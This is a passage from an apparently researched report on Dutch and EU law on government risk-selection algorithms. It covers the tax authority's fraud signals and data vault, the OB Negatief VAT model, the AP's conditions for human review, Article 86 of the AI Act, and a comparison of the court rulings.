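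The court was hearing several cases about the FSV and wanted to know how the minister searched. It sent him written questions and asked the head of the tax authority to attend the hearing. On its own initiative, it also used information that the ministry had been sending to parliament since the spring of 2026 about a "data vault". The tax authority had started to fill this vault in September 2019, a few months before it closed the FSV. The vault holds an estimated 25 million files, some of them relevant to the FSV and to the childcare benefits scandal. The minister had never searched it when answering citizens' requests. The tax authority also had many other restricted digital environments, created over the years for various purposes.

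The court held that, in these circumstances, it could not simply believe the statement that the minister had found nothing about the two citizens. It did not find that he had lied, or that the vault contained anything about them. An official who searches only one system can honestly report that there is nothing, even if another system holds records.

The minister had also read the request too narrowly. He had searched for the FSV and systems closely resembling it, but the citizens wanted to know about any fraud signals the tax authority had kept on them. The court ordered him to search every file, application and system that holds or has held such signals, including the vault and the other restricted environments. If the new answer is also unsatisfactory, the citizens can take it directly to the Council of State.

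The outcome here depended on the court's own questions to the minister. A year earlier, another court had dismissed a citizen's claim that unknown systems like the FSV existed, because the citizen had no concrete evidence, according to VATupdate's *Court ruling on access to personal data from tax and customs administration* (2025), a summary on a tax news site. Hardly any citizen could have had such evidence. The Council of State attached the minister's answers to its judgment because they could be relevant in other cases, so later applicants can cite them.

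The order will be hard to carry out. Checking the 25 million files at one minute each would take about 417,000 hours, or roughly 260 years for one full-time employee. The tax authority will therefore have to search by computer, which may miss a misspelled name or a scanned letter. It has also been planning to clean up the vault, and officials have already removed some files from it at someone's request. If they delete files before searching them, they may find nothing only because the relevant files are gone.

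### When a score is itself a decision

Officials wrote the entries in the FSV, but many of the tax authority's other signals come from software. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave people a new argument about these signals on 7 December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The case concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts.

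A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have to explain it because it had not refused the loan.

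It is unclear how this applies to a tax authority, which often calculates the score and acts on it itself. A high score there usually leads to a check, whereas SCHUFA's customers turned people away. Suppose a nurse deducts €3,000 in medical costs and a selection tool flags her tax return. In one office, an official reads the return, asks for the bills and then accepts or rejects the deduction. In another, the official rejects the deduction on every flagged return and waits to see who objects. In the second office, the tool's flag in effect decides whether the nurse gets her deduction.

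Counting how often officials follow the tool would help to tell the two offices apart, but the figure can mislead, because a careful official would also agree with a very accurate tool most of the time. A better test would be to flag some returns known to be correct and see whether officials notice.

### Five conditions for selecting people

On 10 October 2024 the AP advised the state secretary for tax on what Article 22 means for selection tools. It repeated its conditions in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). A public authority may use automated risk selection without a specific law only if:

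1. it has examined the risk of discrimination and dealt with it;
2. it checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
3. significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention;
4. the selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
5. people can find out enough about the selection.

The advice does not rule out the government's earlier view that only selecting someone for a check falls outside Article 22. But the authority now has to show that people face nothing worse than selection before an official has looked at their case.

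The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. A single request for medical bills is a nuisance for the nurse, but the effect may become significant if the tool flags her every year because she has a chronic illness, or if another department treats the flag as a reason to check her too. This is so even if no official ever rejects her deduction. The AP has asked the tax authority to examine such repeated and linked checks, and pays particular attention to tools that select vulnerable groups.

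Article 22 does not require human intervention if neither the selection nor the decision that follows has legal or similarly significant effects.

### What the tax authority knew about its tools

In March 2025 the AP asked the tax authority about its selection tools. By the AP's count, there were more than 100 in use, nearly three quarters of them in the departments for individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses. The oldest dated from 1994 or 1995. The answers showed how little the tax authority could document:

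| What the tax authority reported | Share of the tools |
|---|---|
| Officials chose the criteria from general experience | 40% |
| Officials based the criteria on scientific or legal grounds | almost 30% |
| Officials based the criteria on statistical analysis | under 10% |
| Nobody recorded how officials chose the criteria | almost 15% |
| A human intervenes | over 75% |
| No human intervenes | almost 15% |
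| The tool uses protected characteristics, such as age or nationality | over 20% |
| The tax authority had formally assessed the data protection risks | under 10% |

It had tested only a very small number of the tools for bias, and had not done a human rights assessment of any.

Some of these figures look worse than they are, because tax law sometimes sets age limits or lets people deduct medical costs, so a tool may have a good reason to use age or health data. Departments also seem to have understood the questions differently. Some described criteria chosen by a panel of experts as "general experience", while others described them as scientific or legal grounds.

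But the AP was right not to accept experience as a justification, because experience covers only the people inspectors decided to check. DUO's criteria had also come partly from experience.

Few of the tools were complex. More than a quarter had five rules or fewer, and only a small number had used machine learning to set the criteria or their weights. A programmer could explain how a five-rule tool works in a few minutes, but if nobody recorded the reasons for the rules, neither the programmer nor the tax authority can tell the nurse why one of them applies to people like her.

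In August 2025 the AP urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing all its tools, citing serious concerns about the criteria (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). The state secretary agreed that the tests were necessary, but said the tax authority was already working to show that its tools were lawful. The tax authority delivered the plan on time, on 1 December. It wants to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and repair any defects afterwards. The AP called the plan a solid basis, but said that pressure from its supervision remained necessary (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026)).

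The cabinet has also responded to a study of how public bodies in general use automated risk selection. It sent this response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), to parliament on 12 June 2026.

As in the DUO investigation, testing for bias requires data on who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. According to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026), the AP decided that the tax authority may temporarily use sensitive data it already holds lawfully, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The tax authority is not allowed to correct a bias simply by adding the sensitive characteristic to the tool as a factor. The permission does not help with characteristics the tax authority has never recorded.

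### OB Negatief: a company challenges its selection

While the AP was pressing for these tests, the tax authority's "OB Negatief" model came before a court. OB stands for *omzetbelasting*, the Dutch name for VAT, and the model's name suggests that it deals with negative returns, in which a business claims money back. If a company charges its customers €10,000 in VAT and pays its suppliers €14,000 in VAT, it can reclaim €4,000. A false invoice can increase the refund, so the tax authority has good reason to examine some of these claims.

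The tax authority used the model to select a company, X BV, for an audit, then imposed additional VAT assessments for 2018 to 2022, with penalties and interest. The company argued that the selection was unlawful and discriminatory, that the tax authority had been too secretive about it, and that the whole audit was therefore invalid. It also complained about how inspectors had entered the premises. The Hague District Court rejected all these arguments, as VATupdate's *Court upholds VAT assessments and lawfulness of risk selection model* (2026) reported in March 2026. Drimble's *Algoritmische selectie door de fiscus door de rechterlijke toets* (2026), a short news item, reports that the court found that the model complied with the GDPR and included human control, and that the court saw no evidence of discrimination.

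The tax authority said that OB Negatief only preselects cases for a person to review and uses only ordinary business data, according to VATupdate. This description does not show which figures in a return make selection more likely, or how much each one counts. The company therefore learned far less about the model than a homeowner could learn about a property tax valuation under the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling. But a homeowner's tax bill is based on the valuation model's result, while the assessments against X BV were based on what the inspectors found in its records. The court considered the audit report and the corrections sufficiently substantiated, VATupdate reports. The company could dispute every correction without knowing how the model selects cases.

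The same court had struck down the SyRI law six years earlier. The facts differed in several ways:

| | SyRI | OB Negatief |
|---|---|---|
| Who was screened | Residents of selected neighbourhoods | Businesses that file VAT returns |
| Data | Up to 17 categories from many public bodies | Ordinary business data, according to the tax authority |
| Human work after the selection | Analysts removed false positives by an undisclosed method | Inspectors carried out an audit and wrote a report |
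| What the person or company received | Usually nothing | Assessments and penalties, open to appeal |
| What the court reviewed | The law itself | Decisions about one company |

Someone who submits a VAT return also expects the tax authority to check it, but a resident who pays a water bill and applies for housing benefit does not expect officials to combine those records. These differences justify a less strict approach to OB Negatief. They do not show that the model is fair, and X BV could not have tested whether it is with only its own file.

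The ruling also leaves open what happens to a business the model selects wrongly. If the tax authority holds back the €4,000 refund until an official has looked at the return, a small company without enough savings might have to borrow money to pay its suppliers, even if the official later approves the whole amount. That would be the kind of automatic effect the AP's fourth condition is meant to prevent. The AP took a similar view of Uber's temporary blocks ("Uber and Ola").

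### What the reviewer must be able to do

The human work in the X BV case was substantial, but not every selection leads to a full audit, and in most cases an official may have only a few minutes for a file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has set out what would make such a review meaningful, most recently in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, its detailed comments on the tax authority's plan.

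The tax authority had defined meaningful human intervention mainly as the reviewer's ability to judge whether a selection was correct in a particular case. The AP replied that how the authority organises the review also matters. Reviewers must be competent to take the final decision and to prevent or change its consequences. They need training, and must understand at least in outline how the tool reaches its result and how their own judgment affects the decision. They must also have all the relevant data and be able to consider individual circumstances and change the automated outcome. The AP's general guidance of July 2025 groups such requirements under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

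The official checking the nurse's tax return would need to know that the tool flagged it because her medical costs were high for her income. They would also need the bills, or permission to ask for them, and the authority to accept the deduction. If she explains that she needed an expensive treatment that year, they must be able to consider this. An official who sees only the word "risk" can still check the return, but cannot tell whether the tool flagged something real. The officials who checked childcare benefit applications were in this position ("Childcare benefits: a risk model").

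These criteria cover what reviewers have the power to do more than what they do when they are busy. An official might have every power on the list and still approve 200 flagged corrections in a morning. To detect this, the tax authority would have to record how long reviews take and how often officials depart from the tool's suggestion, then look more closely at the offices where officials almost never depart from it.

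### Ten failures out of twelve

On 11 November 2026 the state secretary sent parliament the AP's report on data protection at the tax authority from 2024 to mid-2026. The covering letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), called the report sharp and said it gave a clear picture. The AP examined twelve subjects and found that the tax authority fell short on ten, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026).

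Two of the failures concern selection tools. The tax authority could not show that meaningful human intervention took place, and it did too little to prevent discrimination through its selection criteria. Other failures resemble those of the FSV. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), some systems gave too many employees unnecessary access to personal data, and the tax authority still could not adequately track who had viewed it. The tax authority might therefore be unable to find out if an official looked at the shopkeeper's file without good reason today.

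Both news reports add that algorithms may never decide without human involvement. This is stricter than the law, since Article 22 has exceptions, and the AP itself accepts that some automated decisions need no prior review.

The tax authority said it was not satisfied with the results and would look at which improvements it could speed up. It expects to need several more years before data protection is in order everywhere. The AP acknowledged that the tax authority was improving, but slowly, and called for more investment.

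### Do the audit and the ruling conflict?

The court found enough human control over one model, OB Negatief, in one company's case, where inspectors had carried out an audit before anyone imposed an assessment. A few months later, the AP assessed the whole organisation and found no proof of such control. The tax authority uses more than 100 tools and told the AP that almost 15% of them involved no human at all. The two findings are compatible, because the tax authority could have proper human control over OB Negatief and still be unable to show it for the rest.

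The AP found that the tax authority could not demonstrate meaningful intervention, not that it never happens. A tax official may have reviewed the nurse's return carefully and left no record of it. But under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

The court saw no evidence that OB Negatief discriminated. But in 2025 the tax authority had tested very few of its tools for bias, and unless OB Negatief was one of them, nobody had gathered the evidence that X BV would have needed. The court held the lack of evidence against X BV, whereas the AP, as supervisor, holds a lack of testing against the tax authority. The AP's approach is better here, because only the tax authority can test the model, and under the court's approach it can avoid losing such cases by never testing. A court could follow the AP by asking the tax authority for test results before accepting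 that there is no sign of discrimination, much as the Council of State asked where the minister had searched before accepting that he had found nothing.

So the ruling is good authority that a taxpayer cannot escape a well-founded assessment merely because software chose the file, but it should not be read as general approval of the tax authority's selection tools. If the tests planned for 2026 show that OB Negatief selects some groups more often without good reason, later taxpayers will have an argument that X BV could not support.

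They would still need to know that the model had selected them. The AP left this fifth condition out of its request for a plan because the other four already required so much work. It did ask the tax authority to document how each tool works, since nobody can explain a tool without that documentation. In its comments on the plan, the AP noted that officials were still discussing whether a general privacy statement and an entry in the Algorithm Register were enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toezicht AP* (2026) lists a project to examine how the tax authority informs people about its tools, planned to start in the second half of 2026. The nurse could learn from a register entry that a tool for medical deductions exists and perhaps what it looks at, but not whether that tool was the reason an official had asked for her bills.

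## Turning the rulings into statute: advice, registers, the Awb and the EU AI Act

The courts developed their rules on software in disputes about farms, house values and taxi drivers, so people affected by other systems have to argue that those rules cover them too. A statute could make that argument unnecessary. The advisory division of the Council of State addressed the question in Raad van State (2018), an unsolicited opinion dated 31 August, two weeks after the Supreme Court applied the AERIUS test to property tax.

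### What a decision letter should say

The advisory division first pointed out that someone has to turn a legal rule into code, and that people without technical training cannot check whether the code matches the rule. Legal rules also leave room for unforeseen circumstances, but a program can only take into account what its makers built in.

In 2013, for example, average-speed cameras used vehicle length to recognise cars towing trailers, which have a lower speed limit. The system mistook campers and cars with bicycle racks for cars with trailers, and their drivers received speeding fines. When the error came out, the minister saw no way to correct the fines on his own initiative, so the drivers had to appeal. If the letter had said that the system recognised trailers by length, a driver with a bicycle rack would have known what to dispute.

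The advisory division thought the existing duties to give reasons and prepare decisions carefully could solve this if authorities interpreted them more strictly. In its view, authorities should explain in accessible language whether they used automated decision rules to reach a decision and, if so, which ones. They should also disclose in the decision whether they relied on data or decisions from other authorities. The division did not ask authorities to publish every algorithm, because many are so large or technical that publishing them would be impracticable and of little use to individuals.

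It also wanted officials to be able to depart from a program's result when that result would clearly be unjust to someone. It argued that the program only translates the law, so an official who departs from it for good reasons does not necessarily break the law. It acknowledged that this could lead to arbitrary decisions.

Agencies that issue hundreds of thousands of decisions a month cannot consider each one individually. The advisory division therefore wanted a person to reconsider an automated decision when someone objects to it. It suggested that some decisions should never be fully automatic, such as those that seriously affect someone's body, privacy or family life, or that cause serious, irreversible financial harm.

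Relying on objections can miss the people who most need help, because they are the least likely to object. The advisory division therefore proposed that authorities check whether an objection reveals a problem that affects others too, and suggested making this a legal duty. Such a duty might have exposed DUO's bias earlier, since lawyers later noticed the pattern among their own clients.

The opinion also proposed a new principle, a right of access to the government and "meaningful contact" with it. The authority must deal with the person's problem and be able to change its plans as a result. The opinion expressly says that this does not require human interaction. An online service that corrects a wrong address could therefore meet the standard, and a call-centre employee would fail it if they could only repeat the decision.

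The government published the opinion without responding to the individual recommendations. It promised to consider them when carrying out its digital policy agenda.

### When one authority's mistake becomes another's fact

The request to name data from other authorities came from the opinion's analysis of chain decisions, in which one authority's decision uses another's output. For child benefit, for example, parents register a birth with their municipality, and the Social Insurance Bank receives the address from the population register. The law on child benefit defines residence differently from the register, but the bank usually copies the register's address. Once it awards the benefit, it passes that information to the tax authority, which uses it to award a further allowance. An address that is correct in the register can therefore lead to a wrong decision two steps later.

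Outright errors can do much more damage. One man reported his driving licence stolen, but others used it to register 140 cars in his name and committed offences with them. He faced €11,000 in fines or a year and a half in prison. He spent 18 days in jail and lost his job, and the vehicle authority took 16 years to remove the cars from his name.

When something goes wrong in a chain of authorities, each often says another is responsible, because none is in charge of the whole chain. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The opinion suggested a citizens' inspectorate with the power to enforce corrections. But elsewhere Raad van State argued that giving supervisors powers over a whole chain would have greater disadvantages than letting each authority depart from bad data.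 It did not explain how the inspectorate would avoid those disadvantages.

Administrative judges cannot repair a chain either, according to Raad van State's *Digitalisering* (2021), which includes a study by its judicial division. They can annul a decision that contains the error, but they cannot order every authority to correct its files. The person has to challenge each decision separately, and any decision they leave unchallenged stands. Naming the source of the data in the letter would show people where the error began, though they would still have to challenge each decision.

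### Patterns that do not supply reasons

The 2018 opinion distinguished between comparing files and searching them for patterns. If a comparison shows that someone earned more than they reported, the authority can state this as a reason. A pattern shows only that people with certain characteristics are more likely to have broken a rule, while a legal decision usually depends on what the particular person did.

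The opinion called the term "self-learning" misleading for systems that keep looking for patterns and adjust themselves as new data arrive, because they do not understand the world their data describe. It gave the example of software that predicts court rulings fairly accurately but cannot supply the legal reasons for them, because it does not assess the merits of a case. An official who does not understand why a system found a link has the same problem when justifying a decision based on that link.

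The judges' study reached a similar conclusion about the AERIUS test. Courts had developed its duty to disclose choices, data and assumptions in cases about software with fixed rules. With more advanced systems, an explanation that an ordinary person can follow will describe less precisely how the system works. In 2019 the responsible minister suggested that authorities should not use algorithms too complex to explain reasonably.

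The study also examined whether judges could treat such systems like expert advice. An authority that relies on an expert must satisfy itself that the expert worked carefully, even if it could not have done the work itself. Applying this duty to automated systems would be a useful minimum, but a judge can also ask an expert at a hearing why they reached their conclusion. If nobody can explain the system's conclusion, checking that its developers worked carefully does not provide that explanation.

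### What administrative judges can do

In 2004, long before AERIUS, the Central Appeals Tribunal ruled that a computer system used to assess incapacity for work was not transparent, verifiable and testable enough. But later rulings held that the UWV did not have to give claimants all the data or access to the system itself.

According to the study, administrative judges can review only decisions, so they may have to leave a flawed system in place. For example, if a system discriminates against women and a man appeals against a decision that is correct in his own case, the judge can do nothing about the discrimination, even if the evidence is in the file.

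Few disputes reach a judge. According to the study, people file about 2.5 million objections a year, while about 100,000 cases come before administrative judges. A rule that exists only in judgments therefore doesn't help most people unless authorities apply it without being sued.

Judges also need technical help. In environmental cases they can turn to a foundation of independent experts, and the study proposed extending the foundation's work to algorithms or creating a pool of experts for all courts. Registered experts in data and AI were scarce. According to the study, a provision due to take effect in mid-2021 would also let the highest administrative courts invite comments from outsiders such as regulators and digital rights groups.

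Another option was a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret material and argues the person's case but may not tell them what it contains. The judges considered this less than ideal for transparency and equality between the parties. It would still have improved on the SyRI case, in which nobody outside the State could examine the model.

### Should the Awb have a special rule for algorithms?

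The Raad van State pointed to France, where an individual decision based on an algorithm is void unless it states that it was. The decision must also give the purpose of using the algorithm, name the responsible authority and mention the right to more information. The French government's model text begins by stating that the decision was "taken on the basis of algorithmic processing". On request, the authority must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, and how much weight each factor had in that person's case.

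The study said this goes considerably further than Dutch case law. It raised the possibility of a similar right in the Netherlands, and even of a new title in the Awb for digital and algorithmic decisions. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights called for a legal duty of transparency.

The main argument for a special rule is that people cannot ask about software they do not know exists. The Supreme Court's version of the AERIUS test applies only when someone wants to check a result. Under general principles, an authority also cannot be sure what its letters must contain until a judge rules on one. If a faulty letter makes the decision void, the authority has a strong reason to get the letter right the first time.

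The argument against a special rule is that the existing principles already apply to any technology, while a special rule needs a definition of "algorithm". If the definition includes simple calculations, almost every benefit letter will carry the same notice and people will stop reading it. If it covers only advanced AI, it will miss programs like DUO's formula. Neither version would have helped the childcare parents much, because they needed to know which payment they had failed to prove.

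The French duty to explain on request is more valuable than the notice, because the explanation covers the person's own data and the weight each factor carried. The notice is useful mainly because it tells people they can ask. But a Dutch rule modelled on the French one would still apply only where there is a decision, so it would not help people whom software selected for a check that led to no decision.

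### A bill that has not reached parliament

In February 2024, the government attached a discussion paper on algorithms to a draft bill strengthening the Awb's protection of citizens, according to *Reactie op Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2024) by VNG, the association of municipalities. The government consulted on the two documents separately. The discussion paper, *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, named discrimination as a risk, along with decisions whose underlying rules or facts nobody can reconstruct.

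The consultation was about whether authorities need additional rules when they use algorithms to make decisions (Ministerie van BZK, *analyse internetconsultatie algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb*, 2025). A committee of human rights lawyers responded that the Awb needed a fundamental rethink (NJCM, *Algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb*, 2024).

The bill has moved slowly. In January 2025, Van Baarle pointed out in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (2025) that the government had set aside no money for it. The government then promised parliament a progress letter for the first quarter of 2026, but officials were still working on the letter in mid-June, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Verzoek vaste commissie Binnenlandse Zaken om tijdige toezending brief voortgaan wetsvoorstel Awb* (2026).

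On 23 June 2026 the interior minister wrote that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages (Heerma (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*). The consultation and feasibility tests had prompted the change, and the new version would take more account of what agencies can manage. In a Tweede Kamer debate that month, one member complained that the bill had been missing for years, although the coalition agreement now included it. The member linked the bill to the 2024 inquiry's call for more personal contact with the government ("Childcare benefits in court").

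Feasibility is a fair concern, since an agency that cannot answer its letters will not meet a duty to give explanations either. But the agencies' capacity depends partly on political choices, as the missing budget shows. For now, the general wording of Articles 3:46 and 3:47 governs what an authority must say about its software.

### What the Algorithm Register adds

While the bill waits, the government relies partly on the national Algorithm Register, a public website where authorities describe the algorithms they use. Entries include an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and human oversight. Amsterdam and Utrecht already had their own registers by 2021. The interior ministry promotes the national register to other authorities through regional tours, but registration is voluntary and many systems are missing.

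A register entry cannot show what happened in one person's file, but it can help that person find out. If a woman on welfare finds an entry for a model her city uses to select people for checks, she can ask specific questions in an access request, such as whether the model scored her and which data it used. A missing entry does not prove that the city has no such model.

The register would be more useful if each decision letter linked to the relevant entry, as the French model text links to the published rules.

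### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the organisation that used the system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

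The right covers most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act, including certain systems used to decide on public benefits, creditworthiness, education and work. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86's main addition to the GDPR is a right to an explanation that also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had limited drivers' right to an explanation to decisions without real human involvement. Under Article 86, a company cannot avoid explaining its system merely by having an employee make the final decision.

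The right still has large gaps. The act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so DUO's formula and many of the tax authority's simple tools would probably fall outside it. The right also applies only to decisions based on the system's output. If a city checks a woman on welfare because of a model's score and an inspector finds undeclared income, the city could argue that it cut her benefit because of the income, not the score. She could reply that nobody would have checked her without the score, but it is uncertain whether that is enough.

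Article 86 is part of an EU regulation, so it applies in the Netherlands without a Dutch law to implement it. But it does not specify which court or procedure a person should use when an organisation refuses to explain. When a public authority refuses, the simplest solution would be to treat the refusal as a decision under the Awb, as Dutch law does with refusals of GDPR access requests.

### What the digital omnibus would change

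The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, which would postpone the main requirements for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covers the chapter on high-risk systems, which does not include Article 86 but does contain the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that rule applies, while a person seeking an explanation could answer that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III.

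The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a company like Uber to justify blocking drivers automatically, although it would still have to let them contest the decision. The proposal has not become law.

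## What the cases require in common, and where they differ

People have to rely on rulings and findings from separate disputes until a statute specifies what authorities must disclose about their software. Those rulings and findings differ even on who has to explain what to whom.

| Case | What people could not see | Who had to disclose, and to whom | When | How much detail | Human role | What happened on failure |
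|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIUS permits | Assumptions behind the nitrogen forecast | Ministers, later also the deciding authority, to the public | Unasked, in time for an appeal; standard data on request | Choices, data and assumptions | No specific requirement | Ministers had to improve their reasons; the programme fell on other grounds |
| Property tax | How the model built up a value | Municipality, to the owner | On request, from the objection stage | Choices, data and assumptions | No specific requirement | The value stands if other evidence supports it |
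| SyRI | Risk model, indicators and most risk reports | State, to residents and the court | No fixed moment | Enough to check the system, or other safeguards | Analysts' review did not make up for the secrecy | The court set the SyRI provisions aside |
| Childcare benefits | Which evidence was missing; nationality in the risk model | Toeslagen, to the parent | With the decision | Reasons that can support the decision | Officials checked flagged files, which did not excuse the discrimination | Courts upheld full repayment until 2019; a fine and compensation came later |
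| Student grants and Almelo | How officials chose whom to investigate, or the effect of that choice | Authority, to the court | Once facts suggest discrimination | Criteria at each step, and the reasons for them | Officials' own choices had to be justifiable too | Courts excluded the evidence; the minister cancelled the sanctions of about 10,000 students |
| Uber and Ola | Factors behind rides, pay and blocks | Company, to the driver | On an access request | Main factors, their weight and how they applied | Reviewers needed real influence | Daily penalties, and a fine that Uber is appealing |
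| Tax fraud list | The list and its entries | Minister, to the person who asks | On an access request | Fraud signals in any system | Not in dispute | A fine and an order to search again |
| VAT selection model | What made a return stand out | Tax authority, to the company | With the assessment | Reasons for the corrections, not for the selection | Inspectors carried out an audit first | The court found no failure |

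### Eight requirements and their legal force

Dutch judgments formally bind only the parties, but lower courts normally follow the highest courts. "Binding" here therefore means that a rule is in legislation or in a ruling by one of the highest Dutch courts or the Court of Justice of the European Union.

1. An authority must let people check the choices, data and assumptions behind a computed decision. Binding: the Council of State (AERIUS, 2017 and 2018), the Supreme Court (property tax, 2018) and the Central Appeals Tribunal (2019).
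2. People must get reasons for the outcome in their own case. Binding: Articles 3:46 and 3:47 of the Awb for authorities and, for solely automated decisions, the European court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).
3. An authority must hand over the electronic data that bear on a case, and must search every system that may hold what a person asks for. Binding: the Supreme Court in 2018 on case files, and the Council of State on access requests, in Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026).
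4. A human reviewer counts only if they can really change the outcome. Binding where Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The demand that a company prove this for each driver rests on one appeal court (Uber, 2023), and the AP's detailed criteria are guidance.
5. The consequences of a decision must be proportionate to its aims. Binding on authorities: Article 3:4 of the Awb, which the Council of State has applied to childcare benefits since October 2019.
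6. If facts suggest that an authority selected people in a discriminatory way, it must justify its criteria or lose the evidence. Binding: the Central Appeals Tribunal (Almelo, 2017). Excluding evidence because of indirect discrimination rests on one lower court (student grants, 2024).
7. A law that allows risk scoring must make the system checkable or provide other safeguards. One lower court: The Hague (SyRI, 2020).
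8. Authorities should say in the letter which automated rules they used, check whether one objection reveals a wider error, and offer personal contact. Recommendations only: the Council of State's advisory division (2018) for the first two, and the parliamentary inquiry of 2024 for the third.

No single case imposed all eight. Verboeket and van den Brink's summary of the duties in Dutch case law covers mainly disclosure, reasons and the case file. They class impact assessments, which examine a system's risks, as soft law, because the government's guidelines let an authority depart from them if it explains why. The Netherlands Court of Audit found no such assessment for most of the AI systems authorities reported, and none for a third of the high-risk ones. The Council of State has hinted that a missing assessment could count against an authority in court.

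The Data Processing by Partnerships Act covers only four partnerships, but it goes further than the case law. Before a partnership presents an automated result, someone must check that it was produced carefully. The partnership must publicly explain the patterns and indicators it uses, and report errors in the data to the organisation that supplied the data. It may not use algorithms whose outcomes nobody can trace and verify.

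Record-keeping should probably be a ninth requirement. In both the SyRI and childcare benefits cases, officials deleted data that investigators later needed. The Dutch Archive Act already requires authorities to preserve information about their algorithms, according to Verboeket and van den Brink. An authority could keep each version of a model permanently and a person's input data until the appeal period ends.

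Even the binding duties are sometimes breached. In 2025, courts found in thirteen tax cases that the duty to hand over case documents had not been met, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer. Ten of those rulings came from courts of appeal.

### Telling the public or telling the person

The government had to publish the AERIUS assumptions because a farm's permit also matters to neighbours and nature groups. When Uber blocks a driver, the decision mainly concerns that driver, and publishing the details would expose personal data.

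People cannot learn what a system did with their own file from published information about it, or how it treats others from a personal explanation. Discovering bias requires figures for whole groups, as it did at DUO, but none of the courts in these cases ordered an authority to publish such figures regularly.

An authority cannot avoid disclosure by saying that its software makes it impossible. In the property tax case, the municipality said it could not extract the land prices from its program. *Advies van een deskundige of algoritme* (van Amerongen and Schuurmans, 2019) reports that the court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch replied that the municipality had to organise its records so that it could. The Supreme Court then counted the land prices among the documents the owner was entitled to see.

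### Reasons for a decision or for a selection

People can rarely force an authority to explain why it checked them. The VAT company lost its case without learning why the inspectors had checked it, but in Almelo the judges disregarded a true finding because the city had selected people by origin. The two rulings are compatible if people must accept checks in general but not discriminatory ones.

That leaves a gap when a model selects people badly but does not discriminate. If a tool flags the same plumber every year because of irregular income and officials never find anything, the plumber has no decision to appeal and cannot claim discrimination based on a protected characteristic. The best remaining argument is that the repeated checks are themselves a significant effect.

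### When courts accept secrecy

Courts seem more willing to accept secrecy about how a selection was made, as in the VAT case, than about a calculation that determines the outcome, as in property tax. SyRI fits this pattern only partly. The court did not make the State reveal its model, but it refused to uphold the law on the State's assurances alone.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected complete secrecy for companies, and the European court leaves it to a judge or regulator to examine the disputed information and decide how much to disclose.

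Giving a judge confidential access to a system helps only when someone is deliberately keeping it secret. De Poorter and Goossens (2019), in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, note that a system can also be opaque because officials and judges lack expertise, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. They also see copyright law as an obstacle to a general duty to publish source code, and would prefer judges to compensate for the disadvantage that secrecy causes.

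### Striking down a system or correcting one outcome

Only the Hague court set aside the legal basis of a scoring system, and its SyRI judgment left other forms of risk scoring in place. Administrative courts rule on individual decisions, but their rulings can have effects just as large. Appeals against six farm permits helped to end a national programme, because other permits relied on the same assessment. After a district court rejected the evidence from one student's home visit, the minister cancelled the sanctions against about 10,000 students.

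How far a ruling reached therefore depended less on the type of court than on how many other decisions had the same flaw and whether the government was willing to correct them.

### Companies and the State

The fine against Uber is more than 220 times the fine for the tax authority's fraud list. This ratio exaggerates the difference in strictness, because the maximum fine for a company can rise with its turnover, and a fine on a minister only transfers money from one part of the government to another.

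The State has a broader duty to explain than companies do. A public authority must give reasons for its decisions whether a person or a program made them, while the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave drivers a right to an explanation only if nobody had meaningfully intervened in the decision. But companies have less freedom to automate. Uber could not use the Dutch exemption for public tasks, and the AP was stricter about Uber's temporary blocks than about the childcare payments that Toeslagen held back automatically.

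### How closely judges should examine the software

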